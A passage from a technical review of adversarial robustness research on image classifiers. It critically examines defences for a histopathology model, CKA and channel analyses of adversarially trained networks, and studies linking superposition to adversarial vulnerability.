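The impact of an active neuron is therefore its bias, which is the same for every picture. The impact of an inactive neuron is its weighted input with the sign reversed.

Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.1.

| Inputs | Weighted sum s | Output | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
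| (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (20, 10) | 8.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 2) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The neuron's output is nine times larger in the second row than in the first, yet its impact is the same. The impact is highest in the third row, where the neuron passes nothing on to the next layer. The score also leaves out the weights on the neuron's outgoing connections, although these determine which class it favours and by how much.

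The software that drew the graphs may have used a different formula from the printed one. In the follow-up, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues changed the definition. They divide each activation by its layer's total, then subtract the average of the scaled activations in the previous layer. The calculation above doesn't apply to that version, which no longer involves the weights.

Even if the score worked as intended, it would not support comparisons between graphs. The authors warn against such comparisons because impact values are on different scales for different inputs. They consider it legitimate to compare the number of neurons with low or high values, but several of their figures show one graph's impact values subtracted from another's. The counts of active neurons are more reliable, since they depend only on whether an activation is zero.

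### What changed after retraining

Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues ran the same adversarial example through the original and the retrained model. They report that retraining changed the dense part's input layer significantly and the hidden layer less.

The first of these findings cannot be a change in activation, because the input layer holds features from VGG16, which is frozen, and the picture is the same before and after retraining. The authors note this, but they interpret the graphs as showing how important the input layer is. The difference must come from how the graphs assign values to neurons. If each graph has its own scale, for example, a change in the hidden layer could alter the colour of an input neuron whose activation stayed the same. Subtracting the raw activations would have exposed the problem, because every difference in the input layer should be exactly zero.

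The hidden layer can change. For each of 1,000 adversarial examples, the researchers counted the non-zero connections between the hidden and output layers that retraining had modified. This count had a correlation of 0.756 with how reliably the retrained model had learned the example. In the follow-up's graphs, a connection's value is described as coming from the activation of the neuron where it starts. If the same holds here, the count depends on which hidden neurons are active before and after retraining.

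A correlation of 0.756 is fairly strong, since a straight-line fit would account for about 57% of the variation. But we should expect some correlation. With the features fixed, the retrained model can change its answer only through different hidden activations or different weights into the output neurons, and a larger change in the hidden layer tends to shift the class scores further. Retraining the dense part on clean pictures alone and counting the modified connections again could show whether the pattern is specific to this defence.

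The correlation also covers only examples that the model had learned, so it would be just as high if the model had no resistance to any others.

### What changed with an autoencoder

The dense part's weights don't change here, so comparing the graphs neuron by neuron is valid. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues show the counts for one adversarial example that both autoencoders blocked, then describe the trend over all their adversarial examples.

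| | Original model | Initial autoencoder | Middle autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active input neurons, one example | 81 | 36 | 91 |
| Active hidden neurons, one example | 41 | 58 | 25 |
| Input layer, all examples | – | Fewer active in almost all cases | More active in most cases |
| Hidden layer, all examples | – | More active in almost all cases | No clear trend |

In the single example, the middle autoencoder reduced the number of active hidden neurons by 39%, from 41 to 25. Across all the examples, however, the count rose about as often as it fell. The initial autoencoder had a consistent effect on both layers.

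A drop in the number of active input neurons is a poor sign that the initial autoencoder worked. The number fell in almost all of the known examples, but the autoencoder blocked 70.5% of them and failed on 29.5%. If "almost all" means at least 90%, and both figures refer to the same set of examples, then at most 10% of the examples showed no drop. Even if the autoencoder failed on all of those, the other 19.5% on which it failed did show a drop, which is about two-thirds of the failures. The drop therefore occurs in most cases whether or not the defence works, which counts against the idea that the autoencoder works by switching off input neurons that the attack had switched on.

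The comparison also lacks the clean picture, so it can't show whether the autoencoder restored the original activations. If the original model has about 36 active input neurons on the clean version of that patch, the autoencoder may have brought the count back to normal. If it has about 80, the autoencoder has pushed the features into a new state that happens to produce the right label. This second possibility is serious because the large loss in clean accuracy means the initial autoencoder also disrupts the processing of unattacked pictures. Counting active neurons on clean pictures, with and without the autoencoder, would show how much of the drop in active neurons is related to attacks.

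### Following an attack past the detector

Prediction similarity does not change the classifier, so the original and defended models have identical graphs for any given picture. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues therefore made a different comparison, which follows the classifier's activations during an attack.

In the researchers' example, the attack took 100 steps to change the label. The detector flagged it at step 12, but they let it continue so they could record every stage. Consecutive pictures were very alike, scoring about 0.94 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. But the graph had changed considerably by the first stage they show, mostly in the dense part's input layer. For two ordinary pictures from the dataset, the paper gives a value of "around 90", which is impossible on this scale. If this was meant to be 0.90, successive steps of the attack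 were only slightly more alike than two unrelated pictures, and there would be little room to set a threshold for the detector.

They then ran 69,381 test patches through the classifier and counted how often each input neuron was active for each class. Neuron 28 was active on 73% of patches without cancer and 20% of patches with it. Neuron 40 was active on 7% of patches without cancer and 42% of patches with it. They picked out ten such neurons and followed them through two attacks, one on a patch from each class. As each attack went on, the neurons associated with the true class weakened and those associated with the other class strengthened.

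The weights of the dense part are fixed, so the label can change only if the features move towards those of the other class. The step-by-step graphs also show which neurons move most and how early they start. This describes the attack on an undefended classifier. It doesn't explain how prediction similarity works, because that detector uses pictures and predictions, not hidden activations.

The authors suggest that a detector could monitor just the few neurons linked to each class. In the follow-up, they instead trained a detector on whole graphs, and it distinguished clean pictures from adversarial ones with 92.2% accuracy. The redefined impact score alone gave 90.5%. A simpler measure, which marks the neurons that together carry about half of a layer's activation, gave 91.3%, so the impact score had no clear advantage. The follow-up reports no test against an adaptive attack.

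Prediction similarity's results, 0% on known examples and 99.5% on new ones, follow from its design. A known example is already finished, so the attacker submits it only once and there is no series of similar pictures to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) had proposed a detector based on the same idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They stated that it cannot detect attacks that need no queries and is not feasible against a white-box attacker, who can do the whole search offline.

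FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method all use the classifier's gradients. An attacker who has the weights can compute those gradients on another computer, prepare the picture there and submit only the result. The detector scored 0% in that case. The 99.5% figure applies to attackers who run their search through the monitored system.

Attackers who can only query the model can also avoid such detectors, for instance by adding random changes that make successive pictures less alike. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report a newer design that detects up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for users who innocently submit similar pictures. Because there are only two classes and the system returns the opposite answer when it flags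 a possible attack, a false alarm would turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

### Known examples and new ones

Retraining changed the hidden layer, blocked 90% of known adversarial examples and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues found new adversarial examples against the retrained model without much difficulty. Without that last finding, retraining would probably look like the most successful of the three defences.

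The graphs do not reveal this because they show the retrained model only on adversarial examples made against the original model, and the retrained model had learned to classify those examples.

Testing on new adversarial examples doesn't solve the problem if they were made against the old model. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a similar experiment on a CIFAR-10 network. The training set contained all the original pictures plus 50,000 adversarial ones, made with an attack that searches for very small perturbations. The retrained network correctly classified 90.8% of 10,000 further adversarial pictures. But when the same attack used the retrained network's gradients, it fooled the network again.

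*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares training on fixed and fresh adversarial examples. One version of a simple linear classifier trained on clean data plus ten PGD copies made against a frozen, undefended model. Another trained on PGD examples made against itself as it learned. Each version was then tested on new attacks made against it. At ε = 0.2, the largest perturbation reported, the version trained on fixed examples had 40.4% accuracy and the attack succeeded 32.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% and 1.6% for the version trained on fresh examples. The figures for the fixed set are averages with no record of the individual runs, but the difference is large.

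Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is an endless cycle in which each round of retraining leads to more attacks. Their evidence supports this for retraining on a fixed set, but not for adversarial training proper. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) reports that such training can improve the robustness of tissue classifiers to white-box attacks at limits of 4/255 and 8/255. But the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which perturbations of 0.004, or about 1/255, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans and 6.4% on MRI, and concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance.

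## How does adversarial training change the layers of a network?

The medical study retrained only a few dense layers, on a fixed set of adversarial examples. Adversarial training proper can change every layer, and Cianfarani and colleagues studied its effects layer by layer. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether training included attacks. For CIFAR-10 they used Wide ResNets, which are residual networks with extra channels in each layer. The main one, WRN-28-10, has ten times the usual number. They trained it against ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255 and tested it against twenty. They also trained ResNet-50 networks at 4/255 on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two subsets of the ImageNet photograph collection.

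### Distant layers become more alike

A heatmap of linear CKA between the layers of an ordinary WRN-28-10, computed on clean images, shows large blocks of consecutive layers that are similar to one another and different from the layers outside their block. In the adversarially trained network, these blocks almost disappear, and even distant layers have high CKA.

The lack of strong blocks doesn't seem to depend on one dataset, measure or training method. Cianfarani and colleagues found it on both ImageNet subsets, and in a smaller network when they replaced CKA with the Procrustes distance or a version of CCA. They also found it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. Seven networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, some of them much larger, also lacked strong blocks. The networks in the main experiments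 are all convolutional, so the result may not hold for Transformers.

As the attacks used in training grew stronger, with the limit rising from 2/255 to 16/255, the blocks faded and then vanished. Making the network eight times wider brought them back only slightly.

Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialised. They suggest that a harder task leaves a network of a given size with less spare capacity, so its layers can differ less. The narrowest network had a robust accuracy of 50.9% on its training images, so it was probably too small for the task. But the network eight times as wide reached 98.2%, and its distant layers were still very similar. If capacity means the ability to fit the training data, a lack of it can't fully explain the similarity.

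High CKA between two layers also doesn't mean that they have the same function, since CKA barely changes when the differences lie in directions along which activations vary little. A better test of specialisation would be to remove a layer and measure how much accuracy falls, or to train a simple classifier on each layer, as Kornblith and colleagues did.

### A few pictures can create a block

The missing blocks may have another explanation. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks in ordinary networks to a small number of pictures. For each layer, they found the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and measured how far each picture's activations lay along it. Inside a block, most pictures had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude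 larger.

The same dominant pictures appeared throughout the block, and they looked alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network, and white backgrounds in another network with the same design but different random starting weights. A plain blue picture activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did. When Nguyen and colleagues left the 10% most dominant pictures out of the CKA calculation, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

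A made-up example shows how so few pictures can have this effect. Suppose two layers each represent 1,000 pictures along 64 directions. In both layers, the same ten pictures have a value of 100 along one direction, and the rest have zero. Along the other 63 directions, the pictures' values vary by about 1 and are unrelated between the two layers. CKA between the layers is above 0.99, because the shared direction has about 100 times as much variance as any other. Without the ten pictures, CKA falls to about 0.06.

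Adversarial training may therefore remove the blocks by stopping a few pictures from dominating, even if the layers are as specialised as before. This is an inference, since Nguyen and colleagues studied other kinds of training. One could test it by leaving out each network's dominant pictures and redrawing both heatmaps. If the two heatmaps then looked alike, the original difference came mostly from those pictures. The same test would check the opposite possibility, that a few pictures dominate every layer of the adversarially trained network and so make distant layers look similar.

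A heatmap without blocks is not a sign of robustness. Nguyen and colleagues removed the blocks without reducing accuracy on clean pictures by penalising any layer whose first principal component accounted for more than 20% of the variance. Randomly changing the colours of the training pictures also weakened the blocks. Small networks often have no blocks to begin with.

The reverse inference is no more reliable. Cianfarani and colleagues saw stronger blocks when they ran attacked pictures through ordinary networks than when they ran clean ones, even in narrow networks. They regard this as a separate phenomenon because the networks were misclassifying the attacked pictures.

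Dominant pictures also complicate direct comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Cianfarani and colleagues found low CKA between the layers of the two. But Nguyen and colleagues found that blocks in two ordinary networks can also be very unlike each other, because different pictures dominate each network. Without the CKA score for two ordinary WRN-28-10 networks, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to adversarial training.

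Comparing ordinary networks of different widths on attacked images provides a partial baseline. Their early layers were similar, but their later layers became less so towards the end. CKA between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one dropped right after the first layer. The difference in the early layers is therefore probably an effect of adversarial training, while the difference in later layers is harder to attribute.

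### How far an attack gets into the network

Cianfarani and colleagues used CKA to compare each layer's activations on clean pictures with its activations on attacked versions of the same pictures. In ordinary networks, CKA was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last. On ImageNette and ImageWoof, activations in up to a third of the layers barely changed. In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers, although clean and attacked activations diverged more in wider networks.

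They interpret the first result as evidence that early layers are robust even without a defence. The result may show only that the early layers have not yet amplified the attack. The perturbation is still small there compared with the differences between pictures, so it barely affects CKA.

The attack still succeeded against the adversarially trained network on about half of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly, even though CKA was high in most layers. CKA summarises all the pictures at once, whereas an attack succeeds on a picture by moving it across a single decision boundary. Computing CKA separately for the pictures on which the attack succeeded and those on which it failed would show whether similarity in a given layer is related to resistance.

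In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) examined whether these patterns depend on training with labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture and different ones to different pictures. A supervised version also treats pictures of the same class as matches. The researchers compared both with ordinary supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In all three, adversarial training made distant layers more alike and made the activations on attacked pictures more similar to those on clean ones.

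They also claim that greater similarity between clean and attacked activations, especially near the end of a network, makes the network more robust. Some link is inevitable in the final layers, because two pictures with the same final activations get the same label. The evidence is weaker for earlier layers. When Ghofrani and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a whole contrastive network instead of only training a classifier on top of it, distant layers became more alike and both clean and robust accuracy rose. The fine-tuning could have caused both changes without one causing the other. Testing whether similarity itself improves robustness would require raising the similarity directly and then attacking the resulting network.

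### Attacks that transfer between networks

An adversarial example made against one network often fools another. Cianfarani and colleagues measured this for networks of three widths. In the table, each row except the last gives the network that the attack targeted, and each column gives the accuracy of the network that then classified the pictures. The last row gives accuracy on clean pictures, taken from their separate accuracy figures. "AT" stands for adversarially trained, and the number is the width.

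| Attack made against | AT-1 | AT-5 | AT-10 | Ordinary-1 | Ordinary-5 | Ordinary-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-1 | 38% | 67% | 71% | 59% | 68% | 69% |
| AT-5 | 66% | 41% | 67% | 75% | 79% | 78% |
| AT-10 | 64% | 63% | 43% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Ordinary-1 | 81% | 85% | 97% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Ordinary-5 | 82% | 86% | 88% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Ordinary-10 | 82% | 84% | 88% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
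| No attack | 82% | 86% | 88% | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The 97% is probably a misprint for 87%, since it is nine points above the same network's accuracy on clean pictures.

The table shows that adversarial examples transfer worst from ordinary networks to adversarially trained ones. Leaving aside the suspect figure, they lower the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by at most about two points. Cianfarani and colleagues focus on the opposite direction, where transfer is also poor compared with transfer between ordinary networks. They attribute this to the low CKA between the two kinds of network, which drops right after the first layer.

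Adversarial examples made against an adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by 16 to 32 points, and that of other adversarially trained networks by 16 to 23. Yet CKA between two adversarially trained networks stays high in the early layers. If attacks transferred because early layers were similar, the ordinary networks should have lost much less accuracy. In this experiment, similarity between layers was therefore a poor predictor of which attacks would work.

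### Which layers learn, and which overfit

The adversarially trained WRN-28-10's robust accuracy was 54 points higher on training pictures than on test pictures, a problem known as robust overfitting. To find out where in the network this happens, Cianfarani and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each of 100 passes through the training data and compared each layer in those copies with the same layer at the end of training.

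The first two of the network's three blocks of layers were close to their final state after ten passes through the training data. After about 30 passes, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the later layers changed a great deal while the early ones hardly changed. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the overfitting happens in the later layers.

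The timing supports them, but a layer can change without overfitting. With TRADES, the large swings in the later layers disappeared. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) note in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* that TRADES still suffers from robust overfitting. If so, a network can overfit without those swings.

Freezing layers gives more direct evidence. Cianfarani and colleagues adversarially trained a network of width 5, froze its first block partway through, and let the rest continue training. When they froze the block after two passes through the training data, the best robust accuracy was only about 43%. Freezing it later raised this figure, which levelled off at 46–47% from about the twentieth pass. So the early layers do learn something useful for robustness, but they finish learning it early in training.

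Gowda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has four blocks, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They then reset one or more blocks to random weights and trained those blocks adversarially, keeping the rest frozen. Retraining only the first block lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. Retraining later blocks did less damage, which suggests that the blocks aren't interchangeable.

Gowda and colleagues infer that later layers have more capacity to learn from attacked pictures, but the result could also reflect their experimental setup. A new first block has to produce activations that three frozen blocks, trained only on clean pictures, can use. It must also remove nearly all of the perturbation, since the frozen blocks will amplify whatever is left. A new last block has neither problem, but it has to handle a perturbation that the frozen blocks have already amplified.

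Their results on overfitting fit those of Cianfarani and colleagues. Robust test accuracy declined most clearly when they retrained the whole network. Retraining only early blocks reduced the decline but gave lower accuracy overall. Retraining the second and third blocks gave the best compromise, with fairly stable accuracy throughout. The last block stayed frozen in that case, which fits the idea that much of the overfitting happens in the last layers.

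The defence that Gowda and colleagues built on these findings, called CURE, doesn't choose whole blocks. It scores each weight w by how strongly the loss depends on it:

score(w) = α ‖∂L(clean)/∂w‖ + (1 − α) ‖∂L(attacked)/∂w‖

where α sets the balance between clean and attacked pictures. CURE then updates only the weights with high scores. In a large Wide ResNet, it beat TRADES by 2.5% under PGD and had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. However, CURE also keeps a running average of the network's weights and trains the network to agree with it. The gain therefore can't be credited to selective updating alone, and it says little about which layers matter.

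### Channels that stay too active

CKA gives one score for a whole layer. To see which parts of a layer an attack affects, Bai, Zeng and colleagues averaged the activations within each of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 (*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, 2021). They counted a channel as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest channel average.

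In an ordinary network, attacked pictures produced larger activations than clean ones and activated the channels more evenly. Channels that were rarely active on clean pictures of a class became active, and some of the usually active ones became less active. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in size, mainly by lowering the activations on attacked pictures. But roughly 150 channels that were rarely active on clean pictures were still active on attacked ones.

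Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, connected these channels to the network's decision. In a ResNet-18, each class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate channels, so a channel with a negative weight for a class counts against it. If an attack raises a channel from 0.1 to 0.6 and its weight for the true class is −0.2, that class's score falls by 0.1. Yan and colleagues found that many of the channels still over-active after adversarial training lowered the true class's score in this way. The network classified 69.0% of attacked car images correctly but only 16.7% of attacked cat images. For cars, but not for cats, the most active channels were generally those that favoured the class most.

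Both groups tried to correct the leftover activity. Bai and colleagues' method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), adds a small classifier beside a hidden layer. The classifier predicts the picture's class, and CAS then multiplies each channel by its importance for that class. As intended, attacked pictures activated far fewer of the rarely used channels. Bai and colleagues reported that accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack rose from 46.5% to 48.9%.

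In one test of CAS, the attack targeted the small classifier and the main network together, but kept their relative weights the same as in training. Yan and colleagues tried seven weightings and counted the worst result. Under 100 steps of PGD, the network with CAS scored 43.2%, compared with 44.7% for plain adversarial training. An attacker who fools the small classifier can make CAS strengthen the wrong channels.

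In their original tests, Bai and colleagues also ran a query-based black-box attack. Accuracy under this attack was 45.1% with plain adversarial training, close to the figure for PGD, but 83.3% with CAS, even though PGD had found adversarial examples against the CAS network for about half of the pictures. CAS had apparently made adversarial examples harder for the black-box attack to find without removing them.

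Yan and colleagues propose an alternative, CIFS, which bases its channel weights on the two most likely classes so that one wrong guess does less harm. It scored 48.7% under the attack that reduced CAS to 43.2%. This score is better evidence than a change in channel activity, but Yan and colleagues tested their own defence, as did the designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. They also acknowledge that they have only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting the channels helps.

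## Does adversarial training change which features a network represents?

CKA scores and channel counts measure how much a layer changes, but not which properties of a picture it represents, so they can't show whether an adversarially trained network has learned different features or only arranged the same ones differently.

The idea that the features differ goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). It treats a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. Take two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. In simplified form:

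useful: E [ y · f(x) ] > 0
robust: E [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every picture. The average falls to −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. A feature with an average of 2.0 would still average 1.5 under the same attack, so it would be robust.

To test whether classifiers use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training pictures slightly, so that an ordinary classifier put each one in a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the pictures to match, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example, and every cat "bird". A new classifier trained on these pictures gave the true label for 44% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that had learned only from the visible content would have called dogs cats and scored close to zero. The small changes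 must therefore contain patterns that help to identify real cats and birds.

They also built training pictures meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on these pictures can produce a robust classifier, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts. This suggests that adversarial training works by making a network stop relying on non-robust features. But that can't be the whole explanation if some attacks don't use these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. The 2019 definitions cover only pictures and labels, not how a network represents either kind of feature in its activations.

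### How overlapping features give an attacker leverage

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ its strength on a given picture. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of the activations with vⱼ, which gives

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

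The sum is the interference from other features. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

Suppose a layer has a feature for fur, and 40 other features whose directions each overlap with it by 0.1. On a typical picture without fur, four of the 40 are active with a strength of 1. The reading for fur is then 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which the network can cancel with a bias of −0.4 followed by a ReLU. Now suppose a picture has no fur and activates none of the 40, but an attacker can raise each feature by up to 0.2. Raising fur itself adds only 0.2 to the reading, which the bias cancels. Raising the other 40 adds 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves a reading of 0.4 after the bias. Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixels uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features.

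Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in a small linear network that had to pick the class with the most evidence. They calculated the best possible perturbation from the overlaps, and PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When the network had as many hidden neurons as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

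Overlap was therefore enough to cause adversarial examples in this network, but it isn't the only possible cause. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. With two neurons in that layer, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at (a correlation of 0.89). With ten neurons, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, so they must have exploited something else as well.

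### Less overlap after adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They worked with a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

If most features are zero on any given input, they rarely interfere with each other, so the model can fit more of them into the 20 units. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, except for a dip where features pair up in opposite directions. The dip makes sense because activating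 one feature of a pair makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Training new models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In the pair of models examined closely, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. Some adversarially trained models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so which features overlap may also matter.

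Researchers can't set the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes it in these networks. They fitted sparse autoencoders to four stages of ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained either without attacks or against attacks of one of three sizes. When the autoencoders could use the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, since fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate.

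It's unclear which architecture they studied, because the paper names ResNet-18 but lists 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels for the four stages. Those are the widths of a ResNet-50, while a ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The mistake doesn't undermine a comparison between networks of the same design, but it makes the result harder to compare with studies in which width matters.

They also counted how many dictionary features were active on clean and attacked pictures. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. They interpret the increase as a sign that attacks exploit interference. However, a dictionary learned from clean pictures may need many entries to describe any unusual activations, whether or not features overlap. Adding random noise that shifts the activations equally far would show how much of the increase is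 specific to attacks.

### Less superposition, or simpler activations?

The case for real networks depends on what a lower reconstruction error means. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else would lower it, but adversarial training might do so by concentrating the activations in fewer directions.

An autoencoder can have a much lower error on one layer than on another even when both have four features that don't overlap, and so no superposition. For example, its dictionary might have one direction for each feature, but it may use only one direction per picture. If the feature strengths on a picture are 1, 1, 1 and 1, it must leave out three-quarters of the total squared activation. If they are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it leaves out 3/52, or about 6%. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before fitting the autoencoders. This removes differences in overall scale, but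 the activations can still be concentrated in directions that mix several neurons.

There is evidence of such concentration in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, one normally and six against perturbations of the vectors that represent words. In the main comparison, the sparse autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the most robust copy that passed his checks. He also ranked the directions in each layer by variance and fitted a curve of the form

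variance ∝ rank^(−α)

A higher α means that the variance falls off faster from one direction to the next. Adversarial training raised the average α over the layers from 0.923 to 0.987. On the fitted curves, the hundredth direction has 11.9% of the variance of the tenth without adversarial training and 10.3% with it.

Elimadi counts this as support, because it shows that the change in the activations isn't an artefact of the autoencoder. But it also means that the error could fall without any change in superposition. The error doesn't follow robustness closely either. Two of the adversarially trained copies were almost equally robust, yet their errors were 1.124 and 1.143, a gap about 70% as large as the one between the normally trained copy and the most robust one.

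A control could separate the two explanations by fitting autoencoders to random activations that have the same means, variances and correlations as each network's real ones but no sparse features. If the robust network's random activations were also easier to reconstruct, by about the same amount, its lower error on the real activations would not be evidence about superposition.

### When adversarial training adds features

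Bereska and colleagues tried to measure superposition more directly, and their results don't fit the idea that adversarial training always reduces it. Their measure is ψ = F/N, where F is the number of effective features in the sparse autoencoder (a count that gives little weight to rarely used ones) and N is the number of neurons. A layer with ψ above 1 is in superposition.

They adversarially trained networks of several sizes on tasks of varying difficulty. The easier tasks used MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with two, three, five or ten classes, and the hardest used CIFAR-10.

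| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Three classes | More after weak attacks in training, fewer after strong ones |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
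| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

The rows for two, three and ten classes describe general trends, with exceptions. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks ("abundance"), while one short of capacity drops features ("scarcity"). The ResNet-18 results support this, since the growth in the late layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

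More features don't always mean more superposition, though. Each autoencoder's dictionary had four entries per neuron, so the feature count F could never exceed four times the number of neurons, N. If a layer's count quadrupled, it must have started at N or below, where there is no superposition by the paper's definition. A layer with 512 channels could go from 100 effective features to 400 and still have room for each to have its own direction. The late-layer growth contradicts the claim that adversarial training always removes features. To also contradict the claim that superposition makes networks vulnerable, the growth would have to have taken ψ above 1 while robustness improved, and a ratio to the starting count can't show whether it did.

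In the scarcity results, some of the smallest networks, with only eight hidden units, may have dropped features because they had stopped doing the task. This happened to some small networks trained by Mądry and colleagues, which assigned every picture to the same class. Bereska and colleagues relate the feature counts to the size of the attack used in training, not to the robust accuracy each network achieved, so their comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

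The scale of the activations could also affect the counts. If adversarial training made every activation in a layer ten times larger, the reconstruction term in the autoencoder's loss would grow a hundredfold and the penalty on active features only tenfold. The penalty would then effectively be a tenth as strong, and the autoencoder would tend to use more features. Gorton and Lewis guarded against this by standardising the activations. Bereska and colleagues list no such step in their autoencoder settings, and they used the same penalty for every network.

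The attack settings for CIFAR-10 are also inconsistent. The paper gives limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, but the attack takes ten steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel by at most 0.078. Even the smallest stated limit is more than three times the usual 8/255. The direction of the changes in ResNet-18 is more informative than their size, because we don't know how strong the attacks were.

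### Which features does the network drop?

These counts don't identify which features a network loses. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that it loses the non-robust ones, and that this is why superposition falls. He used the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis but set in advance which features would be robust, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70, which he called non-robust, by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at each of four sparsity levels. The normally trained model dropped none at the two highest levels.

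The match is perfect, but the experiment's design makes a perfect match likely. Elimadi set the perturbation's length to a tenth of the average input length, nearly all of which comes from the 30 strong features. Readers can work out the sizes from the data-generating code in the paper.

| | Inputs 78% sparse | Inputs 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | About 1.4 | About 0.9 |
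| Largest value of a weak feature | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Typical length of all active weak features together | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Value of a strong feature when active | 4.7 to 6.0 | 5.4 to 6.0 |

The attacker can therefore change a weak feature by several times its largest value, and can typically erase all the active weak features at once without using the full perturbation budget. The same perturbation changes a strong feature by less than a third. Dropping the weak features also adds very little to the model's reconstruction error, because they make up less than 0.3% of the average squared input. Under these conditions, a model trained to reconstruct inputs under attack gains almost nothing by keeping them.

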